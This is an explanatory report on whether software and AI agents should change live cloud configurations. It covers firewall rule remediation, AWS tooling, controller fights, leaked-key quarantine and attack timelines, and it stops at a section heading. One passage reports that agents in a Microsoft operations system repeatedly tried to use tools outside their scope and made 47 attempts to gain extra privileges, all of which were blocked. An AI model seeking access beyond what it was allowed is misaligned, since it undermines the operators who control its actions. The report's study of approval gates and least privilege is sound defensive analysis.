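# Automated Remediation versus Recommendation in Cloud Security: The Risks of Letting Agents Change Live Configurations

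## What cloud remediation is and who can carry it out

Companies that run their software in the cloud rent servers, storage and networks from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and control them through settings. Many cloud security problems come from a wrong setting rather than a flaw in a program. For example, a storage bucket may be readable by anyone, or a firewall rule may let in the whole internet. Cloud remediation means changing something to remove the problem. Scanning software finds such problems faster than people can fix them, which gives operators a reason to let software fix them too. But the fix usually changes the live configuration, which is the settings in use on systems that serve real users, and a wrong fix can do more harm than the original problem.

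For example, a company might keep its customer records in a PostgreSQL database on a rented AWS server. The server has a firewall, which AWS calls a security group, with a list of rules about which traffic may pass. PostgreSQL listens on port 5432, one of the numbered ports that let a machine offer several services. While working from a hotel, a developer adds a rule that admits traffic to port 5432 from 0.0.0.0/0 (every IPv4 address, in effect the whole internet) and forgets to remove it. Anyone online can then reach the database's login and try passwords.

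### Control plane, roles and infrastructure as code

The developer made that change through the control plane, which AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines as the administrative interfaces for creating, reading, updating and deleting resources. The data plane does a service's daily work, such as running the server or reading from its disk. Adding or deleting a firewall rule takes one short control-plane call, and according to AWS's *Configure security group rules*, the change applies automatically to every resource associated with the security group. If the group covers forty other servers, the call changes their firewalls too. A change's blast radius is everything it can affect if it goes wrong.

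An API call succeeds only if the caller has permission to make it. Cloud accounts group permissions into named roles, which a person or program can assume. A role with read permission can list firewall rules, but deleting one requires write permission. The role a remediation tool runs under matters more for safety than almost anything else about the tool.

Many teams avoid making such calls by hand. They describe the servers, networks and rules they want in files, and a tool builds or rebuilds the infrastructure from those files, which is called infrastructure as code. If the open rule is in the file and someone deletes it directly in the cloud account, the live configuration no longer matches the file (engineers call this drift), and the next rebuild brings the rule back. *Automated Cloud Remediation* (Perez, 2024) describes a case where an automated tool kept removing an open rule and CloudFormation,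 AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, kept restoring it for a whole weekend before anyone noticed. Perez is the technology chief of Tamnoon, which sells remediation with people in the loop, and so has an interest in such stories. According to the article, teams create over two-thirds of AWS resources without infrastructure code. Those resources have no file to correct, so teams can only fix them in the live account.

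### How a scanner raises a finding

A posture-management scanner compares the settings in a cloud account with a list of rules. AWS's version, Security Hub CSPM, runs automated checks against published standards, and one of those checks, EC2.19, covers the example. According to AWS's documentation, EC2.19 fails any security group with a rule that admits traffic from 0.0.0.0/0, or from the IPv6 equivalent, to any of 24 listed ports, including 5432. The check runs whenever a group changes and also on a schedule. When a group fails, the scanner raises a finding, a record of the affected resource and the failed check, here with the severity "Critical". The documented remedy is to delete the security group rule.

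This check compares only a few fields, so it is fast but narrow. The result does not depend on whether a database is listening on the port, what data it holds, or who connects to it. An open port 8080, which some companies use for ordinary public web services, gets the same Critical rating as an open database port, and customers cannot edit the port list. The finding shows only that a rule matches a pattern, so a person or an automated system still has to decide what to do about it.

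### Three designs for making the fix

In a recommendation-only design, the tool can read settings and propose a fix but has no permission to change anything. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which classifies AI systems by how much they may do, labels this "no agency". For example, the tool might write a ticket that advises deleting the open rule. An engineer with write permission decides whether to delete it and makes the change under their own name. The ticket preserves the reason for the change, and the account's log shows who made it. The tool can also propose an edit to the infrastructure code. In the process Tamnoon (2026) describes, the proposed edit triggers automated tests, the code's owner reviews and merges it, and a deployment pipeline applies it to production. This avoids drift and leaves a permanent, versioned record. However, because the pipeline holds the write permission,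 a reviewer who merges an edit without reading it has in practice let the tool decide.

An approval-gated tool can make a change, but only after a person approves it. AWS lists preparing remediation steps for human review as one use of this design. The tool, or a gateway in front of it, holds the write permission, but the approver makes the decision. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for AI agents that manage Kubernetes (software for running applications across many machines), the gateway suspends the call and shows the approver who requested it, why, the exact arguments, and a preview of what would change. The approval includes a fingerprint of that one call and expires, so an agent cannot use approval for one rule to delete another. The request and the approval are then recorded together. In a looser gate, the tool already holds the role and requests approval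 first, so only the tool's own code stops it from acting without approval.

In the autonomous design, the tool makes changes without asking and reports them afterwards. People decide in advance which kinds of change to allow, and the tool decides each case. The log shows that the tool's role made a call, but the only explanation of why is the one the tool produces. The design also requires standing write access. In *Auto-Remediation in SaaS Security*, published on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, the security vendor AppOmni objects that automatic repair often means giving a vendor full administrator rights, which violates the principle of least privilege (granting only the permissions a task needs). AppOmni has a commercial reason to prefer guided repair and was writing about online business applications, but the objection also applies to cloud accounts, because whoever takes control of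 such a tool also gets its role.

One company can use all three designs at once. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* assigns them by environment, where staging is a rehearsal copy of production:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose a change | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
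| Make a change | automatic | notification | approval |
| Delete | approval | approval | denied |

The open firewall rule is hard to classify in this table. Removing it is formally a deletion, which the scheme denies in production, but the effect is closer to an ordinary change of settings. An operator who adopts such a table has to decide these cases individually.

Other papers divide the scale more finely. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) lists AWS's four scopes, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also uses four levels but divides them differently. These scales rank systems by their authority. Shahriar and colleagues point out that two systems can run on the same AI model and differ only in whether a human approves an action before it executes.

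There is little evidence about the upper end of the scale. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 research systems that use language models to run online services, and graded each by what the system did in its evaluation rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen only gave advice, and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes within tight limits, but neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. The audit covers only published research, so commercial products may well have gone further.

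### Why the obvious fix can break production

Suppose the company's warehouse contractor runs a stock system that connects to the same database over the internet, from addresses that change often, and only the forgotten rule lets it in. Deleting the rule ends the exposure but also stops the orders. Perez describes this kind of failure, where a tool closes an open security group without any information about the business-critical application that depends on it. The scanner's input would not have revealed the contractor, though traffic logs or a colleague might have. Perez thinks automation works best where a query can supply all the context the decision needs, and queries tend to miss undocumented dependencies.

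The damage may not show at once. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains that the firewall keeps a record of only some connections. If the inbound and outbound rules are all open to everyone, AWS generally does not track the connection, and deleting the inbound rule cuts it immediately. If the outbound rules are narrower, AWS does track it, and an existing connection continues after the rule is deleted until it closes or times out. On most server types, an idle connection times out after five days by default. A tool that deleted the rule and checked the stock system a minute later could therefore find everything working. The failure would come when the stock system next tried to open a new connection, perhaps days later, when few people would think to check the firewall.

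Most companies have historically chosen to leave production alone and risk a breach rather than change it and risk breaking it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Road to Autonomous Cloud Security Remediation*. That choice may be less irrational than it sounds to a security team, because developers are responsible for uptime and an outage is certain to count against them, whereas a breach may not.

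### What can be put back

Some changes are easier to reverse than others. An operator can restore a deleted firewall rule immediately with one API call if someone kept its exact contents. Reversing a change to a server may require rebuilding it, which is slow and loses anything stored only on its disk. Data deleted along with its backups cannot be recovered.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration, which apply even in easy cases such as a firewall rule: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A cautious operator might fail the second requirement by letting a tool delete firewall rules but not add them, since adding rules is how exposures arise. The tool then cannot restore a rule it deleted by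 mistake. The third requirement makes a rule opened in error harder to undo than one closed in error, which causes some downtime. The opened rule can be closed just as quickly, but nobody can take back the records that a stranger copied while it was open.

Restoring the old state can also destroy newer work. In file experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased a colleague's later edit every time. A more careful merge kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person when both edits changed the same line. The tests were small and local, but the same thing would happen to a security group if an engineer added a rule this morning and a tool then restored yesterday's full list of rules.

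A destructive change can be reversed only if the information needed to restore the original state is saved first. *CoAgent* (2026), a system that coordinates several agents working on the same resources, splits each tool into a step that saves this information, a step that makes the change, and a script that reverses it. For a command that deletes a database, the first step copies the database's structure and contents. No script can reverse some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment.

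Sorting actions by reversibility takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, and when one of them reviewed 148 draft labels with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Their scheme also puts changes to access and availability in the second most serious class, where an agent must ask every time. A firewall rule that takes seconds to restore could easily fall into that class, because the harm to the contractor is the hours without orders.

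### Scripts and agents

Everything so far applies to any software that makes changes, much of which is not AI. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the older kind of automatic remediation as running predefined logic when a problem appears. For the open database port, a script would delete the offending rule whenever EC2.19 fails. The script does the same thing every time, so engineers can read and test it beforehand, but it will also cut off the contractor each time it runs.

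An agent here is software built on a language model that chooses its own steps and carries them out through tools. Given the same finding, it might look through the traffic logs, discover the stock system, and propose a rule that admits only the contractor's network. It might instead edit the wrong security group or conclude that the server needs rebuilding. For Zhao and colleagues, the difference is that a fixed pipeline follows the same path for every incident, while an agent picks its next step based on what it has just found. An agent may therefore find the dependency that a script would miss, but nobody can test in advance everything it might do.

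Some operators combine the two. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, describe a system for running a large cloud provider's network. Its more than twenty agents cannot write to the core platform or to network devices. When an agent identifies a fix, it hands it to a playbook, a fixed workflow that engineers have reviewed and tested. The audit trail links each agent action to the person on whose authority it ran. Over eight months the system recorded no unauthorised writes and blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, so the restrictions had a practical effect. The figures do not show whether the agents requested the right playbooks, because a tested workflow that runs for a bad reason still counts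 as authorised.

Proposals for further automation tend to set conditions. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), also about network operations, calls for minimal permissions, a cap on how many devices one action can affect, automated rollback for every action, and authority that grows as an agent proves reliable. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. The forgotten firewall rule is still a hard case under either approach. Deleting it takes one small call that an engineer could reverse in seconds, and it would close a critical exposure, but it might also stop a company's orders for a day. Which changes may software make to a live system without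 a person, and under what conditions?

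## Fixed rules that repair settings automatically

Operators were using short scripts to repair cloud settings automatically years before language models could run tools. In *Event-Driven AWS Security*, Rich (2016), of the research firm Securosis, published about 100 lines of code that reversed any change to the inbound firewall rules in an AWS account, within ten seconds in tests. AWS had just begun to publish events that could trigger code whenever someone made a control-plane call. By default, the script reversed wanted and unwanted changes alike, though operators could add conditions such as who had made the change. Rich suggested that a company's approval system could save a token for each approved change, which the script would look for before acting, but warned that this "gets complicated quickly".

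AWS later built the idea into its own products. In September 2019 it added automatic remediation to AWS Config, which records resource settings and checks them against rules (AWS, 2019). In August 2020 it released a larger package, now called Automated Security Response on AWS (ASR), which handles more than 100 security checks.

### From event to repair

Suppose the company with the open database port uses ASR. When the developer adds the rule, AWS Config records the security group's new settings and Security Hub runs the EC2.19 check on them. The group fails the check, and Security Hub publishes the finding as an event. According to AWS's documentation, ASR listens for every new or updated finding and places it in a queue.

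The next step depends on a table with one entry for each check. By default, automatic repair is off and a person must select the finding and start the repair, so the design is approval-gated. If an administrator has switched the entry on, the repair starts without approval. AWS's *Enable fully-automated remediations* warns that the switch covers every matching resource in every account and region where ASR is installed, so the administrator should first confirm that none of these resources is open on purpose. Filters can narrow the coverage by account, group of accounts or tag. Automatic repair can also turn off unnoticed. Classmethod's *Let's enable automatic remediation settings again* (2026) describes an upgrade to ASR's third version that did not carry over the old settings, so automatic repairs stopped.

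ASR then schedules the repair, spacing out jobs so that a burst of findings doesn't exceed AWS's limits. An orchestrator in the company's central security account uses a role in the account that owns the firewall to start a repair script there. The script runs in Systems Manager Automation, AWS's service for running fixed administrative procedures, and deletes the open rule. ASR logs the result, sends a notification and updates the finding. It can also open a ticket, but only after the repair has succeeded, so nobody can use the ticket to object beforehand.

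In the last step, AWS Config records the changed group and Security Hub checks it again. According to the implementation guide from AWS (2024), Security Hub keeps creating findings if the repair has not removed the cause. This matters because fixed scripts have bugs too. AWS's *Release History* records that until September 2024 the EC2.19 repair wrongly skipped rules that covered all protocols, which are the broadest rules. The re-check would have exposed that failure, but it cannot detect a repair that breaks something else. It applies the same test as the original check, so the group passes once the rule is gone, even if the warehouse contractor's orders no longer arrive. None of the documented steps tests the application, and an operator who wants the rule back has to restore it by hand.

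AWS Config's built-in version is simpler. An operator attaches a script to a rule, chooses manual or automatic repair, and sets how often to retry a failure, for example five times in 300 seconds. AWS warns that automatic repair relies on periodic snapshots, so it may start on a resource that someone has already corrected.

How much harm that does depends on the script. AWS supplies one that removes all inbound rules open to every source address. It would remove nothing from a security group that an engineer had already corrected. But the script accepts the group's identifier and no port number, so it can't be limited to one port. If the database server also hosted a public website on port 443, an operator who used the script to close the database port would also take the website offline.

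Cloud Custodian is the open-source counterpart. Its users write policies that each name a type of resource, filters to select among those resources, and actions to take on them. According to Cloud Custodian's *Lambda Support*, a policy can run on a schedule, as an AWS Config rule (typically after 1 to 15 minutes), or in response to a control-plane call, in which case 99% of events arrive within 90 seconds. Cloud Custodian retrieves the current state of the resource before applying the filters, so it doesn't rely on an old snapshot. The sample policy in *Security Groups* deletes a firewall rule open to the world and notifies its creator, with advice to ask the security team for an exception if the rule is needed. The contractor would still lose access, but the developer would get a message explaining why.

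In August 2026, AWS released a toolkit that lets an AI assistant write new repairs for ASR (AWS, 2026). These repairs are still fixed in advance, because the AI finishes its work before a repair runs.

### What restored the rule in the weekend loop

Perez describes an incident in which an open firewall rule kept coming back for a weekend. A company had deployed a CloudFormation template, a file from which CloudFormation builds a group of resources, and the template contained the open rule. After an automated tool removed the rule, Perez writes, CloudFormation's drift detection found that the live configuration differed from the template and restored the rule.

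AWS's documentation does not support that last step. According to AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection*, the feature identifies differences, and the user then corrects them. It needs only read permission for the resources and does not run continuously. In AWS's *From clickops to governed IaC*, two AWS account managers explain that customers must schedule regular checks themselves, and that automatic correction needs additional custom code.

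CloudFormation can now revert drift using "drift-aware change sets", but AWS (2025) introduced these in November 2025, eighteen months after Perez's article, so they cannot explain the incident. A change set is a preview of a deployment, and this kind compares the new template, the last deployed template and the live configuration. CloudFormation still changes nothing until a person or script creates and executes the change set. The older kind of change set compares only the two templates, so redeploying an unchanged file would not have restored the rule. H0ukiStar, in *Automatically Healing CloudFormation Drift with Durable Functions*, recalls that engineers typically had to make a dummy change to the stack, update it, and then undo the change.

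Most likely, the company or another tool it used had automated a workaround like this, perhaps triggered by drift detection. This remains a guess, because Perez, whose employer has an interest in such stories, does not name the company or publish logs. The loop is plausible whichever component restored the rule, but with CloudFormation it can only happen if someone has built or bought the part that restores the rule.

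### Why the two tools never settle

Both tools in the story are controllers, programs that compare a live setting with a target and change the setting when the two differ. The security tool's target excluded the open firewall rule, and the restoring tool's target included it. The firewall cannot match both targets, so each tool's correction triggers the other tool, and the loop continues even though both programs are working as designed.

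The tools' speed affects only how long the port is open. If the security tool removes the rule *r* minutes after it appears, and the other tool restores it *c* minutes after it disappears, the port is open for a fraction *r*/(*r* + *c*) of the time. If both take ten minutes, the port is open for half the weekend. If removal takes 90 seconds and restoration takes six hours, it is open for about 0.4% of the time, or roughly twelve minutes in 48 hours. The contractor's system could make new connections only while the port was open, and this intermittent fault would be confusing to diagnose. The security tool would report a successful repair in every cycle.

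Google Cloud documents the same problem in Config Sync, a tool that keeps Kubernetes clusters in line with a set of files, and calls it "controller fights". Config Sync reports an error when something updates a managed object more than five times a minute. This catches fast loops but would miss one that removes and restores a setting once every twenty minutes. An operator could catch a slow loop by counting how often the same finding returns in a day.

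Another approach is to let only one controller manage a resource at a time. Google Cloud's *Managing conflicts with multiple Config Connector resources* describes a 40-minute lease for this purpose, which the holder keeps renewing. A lease helps only if every controller checks for it, and a security tool from another vendor probably would not.

The first remedy on Google Cloud's list is to change the source file to match the setting the other controller enforces. In Perez's case, an engineer would delete the open rule from the template and deploy the updated template. The restoring tool and the security tool would then enforce the same setting, so neither would have anything to correct.

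AWS gives similar advice about its own product, ASR. Its guide warns that ASR's repairs can cause drift in CloudFormation stacks. It recommends changing the template instead when possible, and using live repairs only when immediate action is needed. Since August 2026, ASR's notifications have been able to include snippets of infrastructure code to help teams fix the cause.

Correcting the file first leaves the port open while a colleague reviews the edit. If the exposure is serious, an engineer can delete the live rule first and correct the file straight afterwards. The account managers at AWS suggest setting a deadline for such corrections, such as 24 hours after an urgent production fix. Until the file is corrected, a deployment that reverts drift would reopen the port, although a drift-aware change set would show this in its preview.

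The same paper advises against reverting drift automatically in production. Someone usually had a reason for the change, and reversing it may bring back the problem it solved. The paper recommends alerting the team that owns the resource and letting that team decide.

### The case against giving the tool write access

A loop like this needs two programs with write access. In the 2022 article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, James Alston of AppOmni argues that a security vendor's tool should not have it. Write access conflicts most with the principle of least privilege when an online business application offers no role between read-only and full administrator. A customer who wants automatic repair must then give the vendor control of the whole application, including settings the repair never changes.

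Alston also objects that automatic repair bypasses change management, the process by which a company approves, schedules and records changes. In Alston's example, a network team turns off single sign-on (one login for many applications) for planned maintenance, and an automated workflow turns it back on almost immediately. The engineers cannot work out how to stop the workflow in time, so they postpone the maintenance. The rule that single sign-on must be on is reasonable, but the workflow has no information about the maintenance.

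Alston recommends guided remediation instead. The monitoring tool keeps its read-only role and sends each finding, with repair steps, to the platform the company already uses for approvals and changes. Write access still exists, but in a system the company controls, where one log covers all changes. The arrangement also suits AppOmni, which sells the monitoring. Alston says most companies interested in automatic repair decide against using it day to day, but gives no figures. Alston accepts that it can work for well-tested cases with little variation, in development environments, and particularly in cloud posture management.

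Rapid7, which sells cloud security software and so has an interest in promoting automation, presents full automation as the goal in *3 Steps for Ramping Up to Fully Automated Remediation*. But it also tells customers to start with notifications and to verify that automation will not break anything before going further.

The main reply to the least-privilege objection is that cloud permissions can be much narrower than "administrator". The AWS script for open firewall rules needs four permissions: two to start and follow the script, one to read security groups, and one to remove inbound rules. Rich's 2016 script ran under a similar role, which could remove firewall rules but not create them. An attacker who took over such a role could not open a port, read the database or create a user. If each repair has a separate role, or permission is granted for only one approved action at a time, an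 attacker can do far less with a stolen role than with an administrator account.

It could still do damage, because removing certain firewall rules can take a company offline. According to the AWS guide, ASR's roles are as narrow as possible but often need wildcard permissions so that they can act on any resource. A role limited to one kind of change may therefore still be able to make that change to every firewall in the account. Each extra role also takes work to maintain. In AWS's *Two real-life examples of why limiting permissions works*, the company's incident responders advise weighing that work against the risk it removes, rather than always seeking the fewest possible permissions.

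Even a tool with a narrow role can make a repair in the middle of planned maintenance, so the operator also needs a check before the repair runs. Since December 2021, AWS has let ASR customers add their own approval logic and divert potentially destructive repairs to a script that passes the finding to AWS's incident-management service. The company with the database could use this to close public storage buckets automatically while sending every firewall deletion to an engineer, who might know about the contractor.

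## Leaked cloud keys and the cost of waiting

An engineer who receives a firewall finding can usually take an hour to ask who depends on the rule. The engineer has far less time when an access key has been published, so published keys are the strongest case for letting software act without a person.

An AWS access key consists of an identifier and a secret, which a program uses to sign its control-plane calls. AWS accepts a correctly signed call from almost anywhere, and the caller gets the permissions of the user who owns the key. Unlike the temporary credentials a role issues, an access key works until someone disables or deletes it.

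Suppose the developer who opened the database port also writes a script that copies backups to AWS storage, pastes a key into it, and uploads it to a public GitHub repository. GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public code, and security firms watch it for keys so they can warn the owners. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, one of these firms, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that attackers watch the feed too. Even if the developer later deletes the line, the key remains in the repository's history.

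### A test with decoy keys

In 2023 Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, deliberately leaked AWS keys to study an operation it named EleKtra-Leak. The operation had probably been stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency since at least December 2020. According to Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air*, the attacker seemed to keep a blocklist of accounts that often leaked keys, and one of the researchers' own accounts had ended up on it, so they automated the creation of new accounts with random details. For each test, their software copied a randomly chosen public repository, added a key with overly broad permissions to a random file, and immediately deleted the key, leaving it only in the repository's history. The attacker found keys left in plain text, but nobody used the ones the researchers had first encoded in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as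 text.

GitHub's scanner detected each leaked key and notified AWS, which restricted it within two minutes of the leak. In Unit 42's published timeline, AWS applied the restriction at 13:30:22 and the attacker made the first call at 13:34:15, just under four minutes later. While the restriction was in place, the researchers saw only reconnaissance.

To see the rest of the attack, Unit 42 wrote a tool that replaced AWS's restriction with the original permissions. The attacker's software then made more than 400 calls in seven minutes and started large servers in several regions to mine cryptocurrency. Unit 42 concluded that the restriction would have prevented this.

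The experiment followed a single attacker, and AWS's protection depended on someone detecting the key. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, Unit 42 counted 474 machines mining for the same operation, most likely servers in other victims' accounts. Those victims' keys may have leaked somewhere AWS was not looking. But for a key in plain text on GitHub, an engineer doing AWS's job by hand would have had about five minutes, at any hour, to read the alert, work out whose key it was and restrict it.

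### What the quarantine denies and leaves working

The restriction is a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine, which AWS created in August 2020 and is now in its third version. A policy lists actions that a user may or may not take, and a denial overrides any permission the user already has. AWS attaches the policy to the user whose key has leaked. It does this in response to the public exposure, so it can act before anyone misuses the key.

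The current AWS quarantine policy, last edited in March 2026, denies about a hundred actions. The user can no longer start servers, create users or keys, change permissions, call AI models through AWS's Bedrock service, or read or delete stored files. The user also cannot detach policies from users, so an intruder cannot lift the quarantine with the same key. Everything else, including logging in, works as before.

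AWS says it restricts the key instead of disabling it because disabling it could disrupt production. The quarantine can still disrupt it. The policy does not deny uploads, so the developer's backup script could keep uploading files, but a script that used the same key to read the backups would fail.

After applying the policy, AWS opens a support case, emails the account's security contact and posts a notice on the health dashboard. It tells the owner to leave the policy in place and follow the instructions in the case. The owner has to give the affected programs a new credential, disable and delete the old key, and look for anything an intruder may have changed. An administrator can then detach the policy. These steps require a different login, because the quarantined user cannot create or delete keys.

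The quarantine suits automation much better than the firewall repair. Someone like the warehouse contractor may be relying on an open firewall rule, but exposure alone justifies restricting a published key, whatever the key is for. A mistaken quarantine interrupts the programs that rely on one user, and an administrator can lift it with a single API call. If AWS waits for approval and an attacker copies the customer records in the meantime, nobody can undo the theft.

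### Why the key still needs replacing

The quarantine is a containment measure, meant to stop an attack from spreading without repairing its cause. Corey Quinn, a cloud economist, argued in an August 2026 column for The Register, reposted by ThreatCluster, that it does not contain enough. If the user's permissions allow it, someone with a quarantined key could still reach databases, read stored passwords, delete backups, turn off the audit log, or take on another role with wider permissions. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes that this is one practitioner's reading of the policy, not a demonstrated attack. But the policy is public, and it does not deny the actions Quinn names.

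AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraud that leads to unauthorised charges. That fits Unit 42's result, because the attacker in the experiment wanted computing power. An intruder who wants data or a ransom has more options left. AWS also has to update the list of denied actions as attackers try new ones. Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, reported that AWS added actions to the list in October 2024.

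Quinn argues that AWS should disable leaked keys outright because an intruder can do far more damage than a broken program. According to Techzine, AWS says that quarantine reduces the risk without immediately disrupting customers' systems, and that customers are responsible for replacing their own credentials.

Many customers don't replace leaked keys after AWS quarantines them. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys still worked when retested on 10 August 2026. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users, at least 929 had the quarantine policy attached. For 112 of those, it was the original version, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so the owners had ignored the warning for about three years or more. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked keys. Its study counts quarantines only among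 keys that still work, so it cannot show what share of quarantined keys owners replace.

The same data give Quinn's argument some support. Among the accounts whose spending the researchers could read, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents. Most of these keys probably belong to abandoned experiments, where disabling them would break nothing. Nine accounts spent over $10,000 that month, and suddenly disabling their keys could be expensive. A provider that could tell idle keys from busy ones could disable the idle ones immediately and quarantine the rest.

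Quinn's argument is strongest for root keys, which give unlimited control of an account. AWS can attach the quarantine policy to users, groups and roles, but not to the root login. Truffle Security found 526 working root keys that belonged to companies.

### Attack speed since 2023

Attackers now do more with a stolen key in the first few minutes. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an intrusion that their employer, Sysdig, observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder found a working key in a public storage bucket and had administrator access to the AWS account eight minutes later. By the end, the intruder had used 19 different identities, copied internal data, run AI models at the victim's expense and started a server that cost about $33 an hour. Brucato and Clark infer from the speed, the code's style and some invented account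 numbers that the intruder used a language model. That evidence is circumstantial, but the eight-minute figure holds whether or not they are right.

The current quarantine policy denies the kind of change that gave this intruder administrator access, so a quarantine in the first few minutes would probably have blocked that change. A quarantine after eight minutes would have been too late, because the intruder could carry on with other identities.

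The German trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) calls the eight-minute case an outlier and concludes that most attacks still take days or weeks. It cites the median time intruders stayed in a network, which rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. But this figure, known as dwell time, measures how long intruders remain before the victim finds them, so an intruder who takes over an account in eight minutes and stays for two weeks has a dwell time of two weeks.

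Incident-response firms publish more direct measurements, but these cover all intrusions, not only those into cloud accounts. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. In more than 750 major cases that Unit 42 examined from October 2024 to September 2025, the fastest quarter of intruders began taking data out within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier (KBI Media, *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, 2026). The other three quarters took longer, so a response within an hour or two would still be in time for many attacks. Both companies sell products that promise a faster response.

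A slower attack can also be expensive if nothing stops it automatically. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen in March 2026 after a researcher's application accidentally went online without a working login (METR, 2026). The key gave access to a developer's AI models rather than a cloud account, but a stolen cloud key carries the same risk. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages, so the increase did not stand out. The credits were free to METR, so no bill arrived, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key. An automatic limit would have ended the theft without anyone noticing it. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

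Alerts help only if someone responds in time. After a break-in in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). That is fast by industry standards, but a responder alerted three minutes into the intrusion Sysdig observed would have had five minutes left.

### How long fixes stay open

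Tamnoon's *Close the Last Mile of Cloud Remediation* puts the average time to fix a cloud security alert at 145 hours, about six days. The figure probably did not originate with Tamnoon, which sells remediation, because the same average appears in a 2023 Unit 42 report based on 2022 data. According to VentureBeat, the Unit 42 study covered more than 1,300 organisations.

Tamnoon has published very different figures elsewhere. In *How Tamnoon Rebuilt Cloud Remediation in 2025 (And What's Coming in 2026)*, its chief executive, Marina Segal (2026), puts the industry average at 203 days, while Tamnoon's 2025 report gives 128 days for critical alerts. Such averages depend heavily on which alerts a study includes and whether it counts those that are never closed. Tamnoon (2026) found that 53% of detections across 800 accounts were still open at the end of May 2026.

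Comparing 145 hours with eight minutes also exaggerates the problem, because most alerts concern settings that nobody is currently attacking. Figures for leaked credentials are a fairer comparison. The telecoms company Verizon found in its 2025 survey of data breaches that secrets leaked on GitHub took a median of 94 days to fix, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Verizon also sells security services, but it has less at stake in this number than a company that specialises in remediation. For critical software flaws, a different problem, Verizon's 2026 report showed the time to full resolution rising from 32 days to 43, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

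In a 2025 Palo Alto Networks survey, reported in SMEStreet's *Palo Alto Networks Report Flags Gaps In Cloud Incident Response* (2025), 74% of companies said they could detect and contain a cloud attack within 24 hours. Even if they are right, that is much too long when a key has leaked on GitHub.

Some of the delay is deliberate. Segal (2026), in *Is Automated Cloud Remediation Safe?*, writes that fear of breaking production was the most common reason for open alerts in conversations with more than 800 security teams. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, gives the same explanation for leaked secrets in *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). It found that 64% of the valid secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked four years later. Quarantining a leaked key reduces the danger while its owners work out what would break if they replaced it, but it also removes some of the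 pressure to replace it.

### A quick fix to the wrong exposure

In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had kept a public GitHub repository since November 2025 that contained passwords and administrator keys for three of the agency's AWS accounts. The contractor had turned off the GitHub feature that blocks uploads of secrets. The contractor did not respond to warnings from GitGuardian, so one of its researchers contacted the site's journalist, Brian Krebs, on 15 May.

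*CISA Contractor Left AWS Admin Credentials Exposed on Public GitHub* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the repository went offline soon after CISA heard about it, and that the agency later said it had acted "within moments". But a security consultant who tested the AWS keys found that they stayed valid for another 48 hours. Their validity alone doesn't show what the keys could still do, because a quarantined key can still be used to log in.

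Another key stayed live for longer. Ayrey recounts in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* that on 20 May Truffle Security tested a key that could read all the code in one of the agency's GitHub organisations and change its repositories' settings. The key still worked, and someone revoked it within the next day. Ordinary scanners would have labelled it only as a private key, without showing what it gave access to. AWS's quarantine covers only AWS credentials, but Ayrey counts more than ten separate replacement procedures, across at least six vendors, that CISA had to carry out after this one leak.

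Taking the repository down was the quick part, but copies remained, and Truffle Security later reconstructed the contents from public archives. Developers often make the same mistake. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* studied 22,000 working secrets on two other code-sharing sites and found that most developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, which left the secret working. A tool that automated any of these steps would finish in seconds. The scanner would then find no key in the repository and close the finding, but anyone who had already copied the key could still log in.

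## Two outages caused without AI: AWS in October 2025 and Cloudflare in December 2025

Quarantining a leaked key affects one AWS user, but other changes to a live configuration reach thousands of machines within seconds. Two outages in late 2025, neither of which involved a language model, show how far the damage can spread. In October, AWS's automation erased the network addresses of a database service that much of AWS depends on. In December, engineers at Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many of the world's websites, broke more than a quarter of that traffic while protecting customers from a security flaw.

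### How AWS keeps DynamoDB's addresses current

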